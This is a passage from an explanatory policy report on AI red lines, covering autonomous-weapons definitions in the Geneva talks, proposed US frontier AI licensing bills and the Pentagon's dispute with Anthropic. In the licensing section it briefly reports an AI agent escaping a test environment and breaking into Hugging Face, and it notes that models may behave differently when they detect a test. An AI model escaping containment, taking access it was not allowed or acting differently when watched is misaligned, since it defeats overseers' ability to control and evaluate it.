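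In August 2026, the draft still lacked two rules that the ICRC (2026) requested in a working paper: the ban on targeting people and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave. The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose status does not depend on what people are doing at the time.

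The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that countries can ban a weapon before it is widely used. That ban covers a narrow class of weapons, and soldiers can often tell when someone has broken it. Limits on time and area are harder to check, because they depend on how a commander sets up a weapon each time. The proposal's term "unpredictable" is also vague, since every weapon sometimes misses.

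### Licensing frontier AI

In the United States the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI called for licensing such models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but policy then moved towards asking companies to publish their own safety plans. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

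Senator Adam Schiff argues that voluntary promises cannot last because a company that slows down for safety falls behind rivals that do not (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A licence requirement would remove that disadvantage within one country by making every company wait.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

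| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent assessors with access to staff and internal models |
| Before release | The company needs approval | The model must meet government standards | No binding federal standards |
| Notable extra | Closest to a full licence | Limits on how fast abilities grow | Officials license the assessors |

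The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research, which the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues found hard to put into a red line. Officials could set conditions for each company, so they would not need to define such research in advance for all of them.

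Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies more on inspection than on permission. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill's heaviest duties would fall on companies that have spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. If assessors found a weakness and the company failed to fix it, the Commerce Department could order a remedy after a hearing. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

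These proposals rely mostly on licensing and ban very little outright. In Hashim and colleagues' account, officials would judge models one at a time, and no class of AI would be illegal from the start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would create such a class by permanently banning "superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current systems already beat most people at some mental tasks and do worse at others, so a court would have to decide which tasks count.

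Sponsors also have to choose when a company needs a licence. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, running partly on an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A licence required only before release would not have prevented this. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, which comes closer to preventing such an escape, but this agent escaped during a test. Chemical inspectors have less of this problem because they visit the factory instead of waiting for the product to leave it.

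### Delay, capture and the advantage to incumbents

Licences take time. The American AI Security Act, a separate bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, then by the end of a 60-day review a rival that did not wait could have a model that handles tasks 20 to 40 per cent longer. If all American companies have to wait, none loses ground to another, but foreign competitors can gain up to two months on them.

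Under the same bill, a company may release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency would then approve models by missing deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the general point that a checkpoint before release constrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

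In the driving example, examiners must judge more than 75 per cent of applicants correctly to make fewer mistakes than the age limit. An age limit of sixteen made 500 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. Examiners who are right 90 per cent of the time would make only 200. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, they would also make 500, and the town would have paid for 2,000 tests. Examiners of AI models have a harder job, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

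The system would also be slow to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would come almost immediately. If task lengths kept doubling at the same rates, AI systems would by then handle tasks 6 to 23 times as long as when the law passed.

Capture is the risk that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The revised FRONTIER Act would at first let developers choose their own assessors, who would then have a reason to please them. To address this, Trahan would have the Commerce Department take over the choice once there were enough licensed assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competition between verifiers works better than fixed rules because the technology changes so fast.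 His argument holds only if verifiers compete to be accurate, and they may compete to be lenient instead if companies choose them.

Government evaluators would avoid that conflict, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks they could also be faster, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. But with government evaluators, a president could use licences to reward friends and punish critics. That danger exists even without a licensing law. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them. A licensing law could at least set out the grounds for refusal and give companies a right of appeal.

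The last common objection is that licences protect incumbents, because a large company can afford the lawyers and a start-up cannot. OpenAI's early support for licensing made some critics suspicious for this reason. FRONTIER's $5 billion threshold largely meets the objection, since the heaviest duties would fall on the incumbents and a start-up would be free of them for years. The objection is stronger against the framework in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), which would make every AI company obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. But with a high threshold, a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heaviest checks. The July version would still make every frontier developer, whatever its size, publish a report on its model's abilities and risks and tell the Commerce Department about critical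 safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. For a small company, though, these duties would mostly rely on its own account of its safety.

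## The case for leaving the edge to existing law and national judgement

Safety margins and licensing systems both require new rules, and some governments doubt that AI weapons need any. Russia's delegate made this case in Geneva in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare a conference on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that international humanitarian law, which limits what armies may do in war, already applies in full to weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing argument for adding "preventive" restrictions or prohibitions. He also said that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control over them.

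### What existing law already forbids

The law of war bans attacks on civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. These rules apply to every weapon. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell a soldier from a shopkeeper, breaks the law whether a pilot or a computer picks the target.

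On this view, a treaty banning "indiscriminate autonomous weapons" would only repeat existing law. It might even weaken that law, since lawyers could argue that states had meant to permit whatever the new ban left out. Panama, which wants a new treaty, saw a similar danger. Its delegate said in Geneva that states must not read the non-binding text agreed so far as contradicting existing prohibitions.

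The same reasoning applies outside war. Someone who uses a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud, and an employer whose software rejects women breaks discrimination law. Courts can apply these laws to new products because the laws concern what people do to each other, whatever tool they use.

But courts mostly act after the harm. They can punish a commander for attacking a market only once he has done it, which is too late to prevent the irreversible harms that worry campaigners for red lines. States that joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. This helps, but each state checks its own weapons, and few publish the results.

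### The cost of banning early

An early ban needs a definition of something that is still changing. The American delegate in Geneva said that governments had long failed to agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was advancing so fast and they did not want to cover too much or too little. Read literally, the US Defense Department's definition could include landmines, which need no operator once in place, so the department's rule excludes mines by name. The department can make such a correction whenever it likes, whereas members of the chemical weapons treaty first amended its lists after 22 years.

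A ban can also block a weapon that would have spared civilians. As an invented example, if soldiers who pick targets themselves hit the wrong one in 10 of every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 6, an army that makes 1,000 attacks would hit 40 fewer wrong targets with the autonomous weapon. But if the weapon is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk, the army may attack more often, and beyond about 1,667 attacks it would hit more wrong targets than the soldiers would have in 1,000. Russia's delegate offered no real figures for his claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm.

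India's delegate added that states "inhabit different security realities". A country that expects hundreds of missiles to arrive at once needs defences that fire faster than anyone can approve each shot, while a country with friendly neighbours can accept a stricter rule. Austria's delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. If one army counts approval of a target area as human control and its enemy requires approval of every shot, the stricter army is at a disadvantage and has a reason to abandon its rule.

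The United States took a milder position than Russia. It asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow those rules.

### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It bans no class of weapon, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

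This standard does not require a person to approve each shot. Judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long. A ship's crew exercises judgement when it switches on the missile defences. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for vehicles over a town for six hours has also made some decisions, but the word "appropriate" leaves open whether they are enough. Senior officials must decide that case by case.

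For most autonomous weapons, those officials review the design before development begins and again before soldiers receive the weapon. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the check that the weapon is lawful. The procedure resembles a licence, except that the Department of Defense both applies for it and grants it.

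In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. Tan (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026) argued in July that the directive's definitions need only an update, though he thinks nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Supporters of national judgement can point out that no treaty could change so quickly. But the president and the Pentagon can also loosen the directive quickly, without a vote in Congress.

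### Whether officials follow their own guidelines

Leaving the edge to national judgement works only if officials apply the standards that they have set themselves. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the tenets work in practice. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help soldiers make tactical decisions. The results appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a public radio report:

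| What officials told GAO | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten are too few to show how common these problems are. The officials also did not break a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo", not a department instruction.

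The staffing figures are better evidence about the system as a whole. In 2023, the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the tenets got permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the understaffing and clarify who is responsible for oversight, but it had not carried them out by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

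### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also tried to make existing law the only limit in its contracts with AI companies. This led to a legal fight with Anthropic over its AI model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

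American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for buying AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

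Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance because it considered the law out of date. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements from data brokers, often without a warrant. Turning such records into a profile of everyone in a city would once have taken thousands of analysts, so Congress had little need to forbid it. If AI can do the work cheaply, such profiling becomes practical while remaining lawful.

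Autonomous warfare raised a different issue, because Anthropic thought Claude could not yet do it reliably. If Claude cannot tell soldiers from civilians, an army that lets it choose targets in a town already breaks the law of war, so the phrase "all lawful uses" excludes this too. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the rule than about who should judge whether Claude is good enough. Anthropic knew how the model had performed in training and tests, and the Pentagon knew what it would use the model for.

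Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's business partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

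Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Two laws, two results

Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in a federal appeals court in Washington, and the two courts reached opposite results:

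| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Who decided | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
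| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms openly. On her reading, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

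Pentagon officials had acted as if they agreed. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the risk assessment, although Pentagon regulations gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin ruled that the designation broke Section 3252 and that the government violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and denying it due process.

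Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must also mean something hostile because it comes at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas disagreed and held that a company manipulates a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) in RedState, a conservative news site, he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

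The majority also worried about reliability. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin discussed one case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and she found no sign of bad faith.

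Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The different wording explains much of the split, and Katsas relied on it to distinguish Lin's ruling. It also raises Fuller's question of how far a rule's purpose should guide the reading of its words. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show what kind of threat it had in mind. A judge who starts with that threat is more likely to give "manipulate" a hostile meaning.

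The courts disagreed about free speech even though the same constitutional right was at stake in both cases, so wording does not explain the disagreement. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The majority in Washington found no causal connection between the criticism and the designation, and thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anyone who wants to leave the edge of a ban to existing law has to accept that courts may read the same facts differently.

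Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

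For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. Lin's order still blocks the broader measures. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that a defence contractor may not have to give up Claude in unrelated commercial work.

### A private line stricter than the law

Anthropic's two restrictions were prohibitions the company set itself. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The dispute was about what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

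Supporters of the Pentagon object that Anthropic's unelected executives would be limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that armed forces face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

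The restrictions gave Anthropic less control than this suggests. They were promises in a contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. They also could not prevent the military from using another company's model. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a company's refusal to allow a use prevents it only if every other capable supplier also refuses.

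A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" also accepts any later changes to the law, or to its interpretation, by Congress, the president and the courts. If a revised Directive 3000.09 lets weapons operate with less human judgement, the clause will cover those weapons without new negotiation. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would not have changed with the directive.

The Washington ruling makes it riskier for other companies to set their own limits. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. AI companies are more exposed because they routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Under Katsas's reading, the Pentagon could treat that training as manipulation whenever it might disrupt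 something the military wants to do, and officials would have wide discretion over which company to exclude.

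## Defining the banned thing by capability, purpose or effect: autonomous weapons

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare bound one customer, so a dispute over its meaning involved two parties. An international rule has to mean the same thing to armies that do not trust each other. Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on what such a rule should cover. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that they work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

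From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for ten days a year. Their mandate was to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration.

### What the December 2025 draft covered

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set the parameters of the target or a particular use kills nobody.

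Without the first clarification, an army could claim that its drone was not autonomous because an officer had set it to look for tanks. Without the second, the army could claim that a weapon sent to destroy an unmanned radar station was not "lethal".

The word "identify" caused trouble because it adds a third task. Sari (2026), who studies what it means for a weapon to select a target, quotes a definition under which a weapon need only be able to "select and engage" targets without human intervention. Suppose a person identifies ten vehicles as enemy tanks, and the weapon then chooses one and fires. The weapon has done only two of the three tasks, so a lawyer could argue that the draft doesn't cover it. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair restored "identify" in December and added the first clarification to address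 this concern, but some observers thought the clarification was not enough.

States were still arguing about the word "lethal" in the group's last week, according to automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, which would have made the definition depend partly on effect. Panama objected that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage, so a rule about killing alone would reinterpret that law. New Zealand said that "lethal", if added, would have to refer to what the weapon can do, not to what happened on a given day. The chair left the clarification in place.

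### What the verbs do

The draft covers far more weapons than it bans. Its verbs show which rules the group thought firm:

| Wording in the December 2025 draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law of war; using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires; attacking civilians |
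| "shall refrain" | Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war |
| "is needed" | Human judgement and control appropriate to the context |
| "should" | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; a way to deactivate the weapon in time; legal reviews, testing and training |

The first row covers the core of the ban. No government defends a weapon that cannot distinguish a market from a barracks, so the group could write "prohibited" without much argument. The last row covers the cases on which governments disagree. A drone does not break the rules merely by circling a town for six hours looking for vehicles. Its commander "should" limit the time and area, but the drone is illegal only if the commander cannot anticipate and limit what it will do.

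Acheson reports that some of the observers who met the chair in January 2026 wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. They also noticed how much depended on single words. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning as it flies. Widening its search area by a tenth might or might not count as significant. The chair later replaced such wording with "material", which he thought less ambiguous.

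The second row had an exception that let states keep weapons they could not lawfully use, in the minimum quantity needed to train soldiers and develop countermeasures. According to Acheson, the chair had taken this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Critics replied that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting duties, so outsiders would not know how many weapons a state had kept or why.

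### How much the prohibitions add

The December draft forbids no weapon that existing law allows, because its bans repeat the law of war. Even its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate extends only as far as the law of war "in the circumstances of their use". According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the paragraph containing this ban puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

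A written ban has some practical value. A commander who reads it knows he must ask, before launch, whether he can predict what the weapon will hit, and a prosecutor could cite it if he did not ask. But a state that thinks its current weapons are lawful would have no reason to give any of them up.

The two rules the ICRC wanted to add, a ban on targeting people and a limit to objects that are military by nature, would pass the test. Existing law lets an army put a civilian bus on a weapon's target list while the bus is carrying soldiers, even though the weapon may find it later, full of commuters. The second rule would keep civilian buses off the list.

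Some states wanted to ensure that the text created no duties. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that every "must" in the final text reflects only obligations that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews gives it no new duties. The delegate added that the references to human control set no new standard and do not require constant control over a weapon.

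### Capability instead of purpose

Hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read his understanding of the definition into the record. According to the United Nations' machine-generated, unofficial transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. The definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", nor on its primary function. The group had considered proposals of that kind but had not adopted them.

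Ireland had warned earlier in the week that a reference to design would open a loophole. For example, a pilot might normally guide a missile by video link, but the missile can find a target by itself if the enemy jams the link. Its maker can truthfully describe it as a guided missile with a backup mode. A definition based on purpose would then exclude it, even though such missiles might find most of their targets by themselves in a war with heavy jamming. A definition based on capability would cover it from the start.

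Defining a ban by purpose works better for chemicals than for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention can restrict phosgene according to its purpose because a factory may want it for making plastics. Every missile is meant for attacking things, so purpose does little to separate acceptable missiles from unacceptable ones.

A definition based on capability has a drawback too, because it covers many ordinary modern weapons. On the chair's reading, a drone whose pilot approves every strike is an autonomous weapon if its software could strike without him. This breadth is tolerable only because the text bans so few of the weapons it covers. If a total ban used the same definition, armies would have to scrap drones that they never use autonomously.

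Software also makes a weapon's capability hard to determine. An update can quickly add an autonomous mode, and a maker can sell a weapon with that mode locked and sell the key later. It is unclear whether a locked weapon "is capable of" what the lock prevents. When the states met again in September to prepare for the November conference, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the group had failed to settle, according to the United Nations.

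### One munition, two orders

Under the hardest sentence in the definition, a weapon does not count as autonomous if it attacks a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Some exclusion of this kind is hard to avoid, since many existing missiles steer themselves to a target after launch. But states disagreed about how much choice this exclusion leaves to the machine.

A munition that can fly for several hours and recognise armoured vehicles could be used in two ways. In the first case, a reconnaissance drone films a column of twelve tanks on a river road. The operators decide to attack that column and launch the munition, which picks one of the tanks and dives. In the second case, the operators have not seen any vehicles. They send the same munition to a 20-by-20-kilometre square of countryside, programmed to hit any armoured vehicle it finds there.

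In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, and gave the example of a particular formation. The column is such a group, so the first attack falls under the exclusion. The second attack does not, because "any armoured vehicle" is a category within which the munition selects what to hit.

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred to speak of a "group of specific targets". Moving one word changes the middle case:

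| Order given to the munition | "Specific group of targets" | "Group of specific targets" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one of these twelve tanks, each of which the operators have marked | Excluded | Excluded |
| Hit any vehicle in this column | Excluded | Covered |
| Hit any armoured vehicle in this area | Covered | Covered |

The middle row matters if an ambulance is driving in the tank column. Operators who had marked each tank would have left the ambulance out, but operators who had marked the whole column would be relying on the munition not to strike it.

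The exclusion's other weakness concerns time. Brazil, supported by Ireland, Panama and others, wanted the exclusion to take account of when and where the attack happens. Ireland's delegate said that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operators' original assessment becomes. If the column can drive at 30 kilometres an hour and the munition arrives after ten minutes, the tanks are within 5 kilometres of where the operators saw them, an area of about 80 square kilometres. After three hours they could be anywhere within 90 kilometres, an area of about 25,000 square kilometres. By then the munition has to search for the column, may meet a different one, and cannot detect whether the crews have surrendered. In den Bosch's explanation did not mention a time limit.

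His account also leaves unclear whether the exclusion depends on what a munition can do or on what its operators order it to do. If "is capable of" applies to the whole definition, a munition that can hunt any armoured vehicle is an autonomous weapon even when its operators send it after one column, and the exclusion would cover only munitions that cannot hunt more widely. If the exclusion depends on the order, the same munition can be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next, so the definition depends on use after all. His general statement fits the first reading, but his example of a formation fits the second.

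Neither order is banned as such. The second may be lawful in an empty desert where only the enemy has armour, and the first may be unlawful if the column is passing a school. The definition decides only whether the extra measures on human control apply. The exclusion is very useful to an army that wants to avoid those measures, because the army could describe almost any group of vehicles as one that its staff had determined.

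### The last day

The revised draft that In den Bosch circulated on 3 September already omitted the paragraph telling states to refrain from making or transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations' transcript, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" would have weakened states' existing duties. He suggested that a later negotiation could take it up. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text, and Switzerland called the draft the minimum on which it could move forward.

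The next day, opposition from the United States and Russia put agreement in doubt, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Two diplomats quoted in the article said the United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans wanted a deal.

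The meeting ran through the night. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what had gone from the text by the time the group adopted it in the early hours of 5 September:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to international law beyond the law of war
- ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

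The definition survived, as did the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law and the statement that compliance requires human control and judgement.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. A Washington Post report of 26 September gives more detail, citing three people familiar with the closed talks and documents the newspaper had seen. According to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, each side with about ten legal experts, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The Post also reports another deletion, of a provision that humans should review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

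The evidence that somebody cut the text late is strong. Austria told the other states on the record that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama complained that ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control were missing. The evidence about who did it is good but comes from critics and unnamed participants. Neither the State Department nor the Russian Foreign Ministry answered the Post's questions. The best clue to their reasoning may be In den Bosch's remark on 3 September that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms in the law of war.

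Removing the references to reliability matters more than some of the other cuts. A weapon that hits the wrong vehicle one time in ten is unreliable, but a commander can anticipate its effects on average, so it might pass the remaining ban. Its defenders would no longer have to address its reliability.

The review of AI-identified targets would have mattered most, because a strict version of it would come close to banning weapons that choose their own targets. It might also have applied to systems that are not weapons, such as a chatbot that suggests targets to officers, which falls outside the definition because it attacks nothing. According to IANS, the Post had earlier reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. At that rate, a single reviewer would have about 86 seconds to check each target.

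The text is also narrower because it no longer covers international law beyond the law of war. The ICRC had warned that police forces might adopt autonomous weapons made for use against people. Human rights law lets police use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, while the law of war has no such general rule for force against enemy soldiers. The remaining text therefore gives little guidance on police drones.

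Together, the cuts leave a text that defines weapons by their capabilities and mainly restricts how armies use them. It places tighter limits on a commander who launches a weapon that cannot comply with the law than on an engineer who builds one.

### "Elaborate"

The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. These conferences take place every five years. By that September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were full parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its 128 parties.

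The parties to the convention act by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Campaigners wanted a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia had also held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights.

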